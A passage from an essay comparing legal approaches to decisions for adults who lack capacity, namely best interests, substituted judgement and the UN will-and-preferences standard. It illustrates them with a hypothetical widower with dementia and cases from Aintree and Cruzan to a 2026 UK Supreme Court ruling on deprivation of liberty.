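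Small reforms can fail because they are small, as Fourier's followers said of the American phalanxes, and they can leave a great injustice in place for decades. But a large reform can still be easy to reverse. For example, if a university's students would like to leave TikTok only if everyone did, the university could organise a four-week break for all of them, then let them vote on whether to continue it.

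### Deciding for someone who can't

The law has to deal with these problems whenever someone can't make a decision and another person must make it for them. Imagine a widower with dementia who lives in a care home. Years ago, he told his daughter that he would rather die in his own kitchen than live in an institution. Now he eats well and jokes with the staff, but most evenings he asks to go home. His doctor expects that he would have a bad fall within weeks of going home.

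| | Mental Capacity Act 2005 (England and Wales) | Substituted judgement (many US states) | UN disability committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the question? | What is in his best interests? | What would he have chosen? | What is the best interpretation of his will and preferences? |
| What is the main evidence? | His past and present wishes, beliefs and values; the views of people close to him; medical facts | Written instructions, earlier remarks, his values, relatives' testimony | What he says and does now, and what he said and valued before |
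| Who may contest the answer? | He, his family or the care provider, in the Court of Protection | Usually relatives, doctors or the care home, in a state court | He may refuse support, and others may challenge a supporter who ignores his will |

The leading English case on best interests is the UK Supreme Court's *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James* (2013). It concerned whether doctors could withhold certain treatments from a gravely ill man, David James, if he got worse. As the barristers at 39 Essex Chambers report, the court declined to ask what a reasonable patient would think. It held that best interests must be considered from the patient's own point of view, but that his wishes need not prevail: "We cannot always have what we want." A judge could therefore accept that the widower wants to go home and still keep him where he is. Judges must consider his wishes,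 but the law doesn't specify how much weight to give them, so two careful judges could decide the same case differently.

Under substituted judgement, the widower's remark about his kitchen would count for more. His daughter would be the main witness, although relatives in the surrogate studies were right only about 68% of the time. If nobody knows what a patient would have chosen, these states usually decide by the patient's best interests instead.

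Some states require stronger proof when the decision could end a life. A car crash in Missouri in 1983 left Nancy Cruzan permanently unconscious, and her parents asked the hospital to stop feeding her through a tube. Missouri's highest court refused because there was no clear and convincing evidence that she would have wanted this. In 1990, the US Supreme Court held that a state may demand such evidence. In a survey of American judges published in 1982, the average judge took "clear and convincing" to mean about 75% likely. By the threshold formula, that standard makes sense if wrongly ending treatment is three times as bad as wrongly continuing it. The Supreme Court majority reasoned that a mistaken decision to continue can be corrected later, unlike a mistaken decision to stop. Justice William Brennan objected in his dissent that either mistake is irrevocable from the patient's point of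 view, because years of unwanted treatment can't be undone.

In 2014, the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities rejected the best-interests standard for adults. It said others should first make serious efforts to support a person in deciding. If they still can't establish what the person wants, they should act on the best interpretation of his will and preferences. The widower's supporters would have to look hard for a way to get him home with help, and could not refuse just because he might fall. This protects him from people who think they know what is good for him, but it doesn't settle whether to go by his joking at breakfast or his requests to leave in the evening.

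Ireland has moved towards this approach. Since 2023, its law has provided several kinds of support, though if support isn't enough, a court can still appoint someone to decide. In 2023, the Uniform Law Commission in the United States approved a new model law on healthcare decisions, which each state can adopt or ignore.

In England and Wales, the Law Commission proposed in 2017 that decision-makers should give particular weight to a person's wishes and feelings, but the 2019 Act that followed left this out. As Browne Jacobson's *Liberty Protection Safeguards 2026 consultation announced* explains, the Act also created a new system for authorising people's confinement in care. It was due to start in 2020, but governments have repeatedly postponed it and it has never come into force.

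In the biggest recent change, seven UK Supreme Court judges unanimously overruled the 2014 *Cheshire West* decision on 2 June 2026. Under that decision, the state had deprived people of their liberty if they lacked the capacity to consent, were under continuous supervision and control, and weren't free to leave, even if they were happy where they were. According to *Rule of law* (Walker, 2026), the safeguards this triggered included two independent assessors, a representative and a route to court.

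Courts must now look at a person's whole situation, and someone without legal capacity can sometimes give valid consent to being confined. The government's guidance, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), says that the person must be aware of their surroundings, have a basic understanding and be able to express that they accept the arrangement. If there is serious doubt, nobody may conclude that the person has consented. The guidance tells staff not to mistake compliance for consent, and to consider whether sedation, fear, pressure or a wish not to be a burden is affecting what the person says.

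The ruling takes the widower's attitude more seriously but may make it harder to check. If the staff decide that he is content, he may lose the independent assessors who would have found out whether he is. Disability charities reacted with alarm. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *AGNI resources* (2026), by a barrister who took part in the case, points out that the court relied heavily on other legal safeguards. The widower's protection will therefore depend on how well those safeguards work in practice.

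Early cases suggest that judges won't easily treat contentment as consent. Weightmans' *Picking Up The Pieces* (2026) describes a young woman with a learning disability who, according to her grandmother, wanted to come home. The young woman had said "lots of different things to different people at different times", so the judge drew no conclusion about her consent. The judge found that staying in supported living was best for her but deprived her of her liberty. In Solicitors Journal's *Re BM (Deprivation of Liberty)* (2026), a 16-year-old boy with autism and a severe learning disability lived behind locked doors with at least three staff watching him. He treated the place as home, and the judge decided, in a finely balanced case, that he was not deprived of his liberty. But the judge would not have found that he had consented, because he trusted his carers without appreciating the restrictions.

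In July, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned the government about the ruling. According to Mondaq's *The Government's AGNI Response* (2026), the government promised more guidance in the autumn but announced no plans for legislation. It had said in October 2025 that it would consult on the postponed system in 2026, but the British Institute of Human Rights' *AGNI* notes that the guidance issued after the ruling did not mention this. For now, the widower's care staff will often be the first to judge whether anyone else needs to ask him what he wants.
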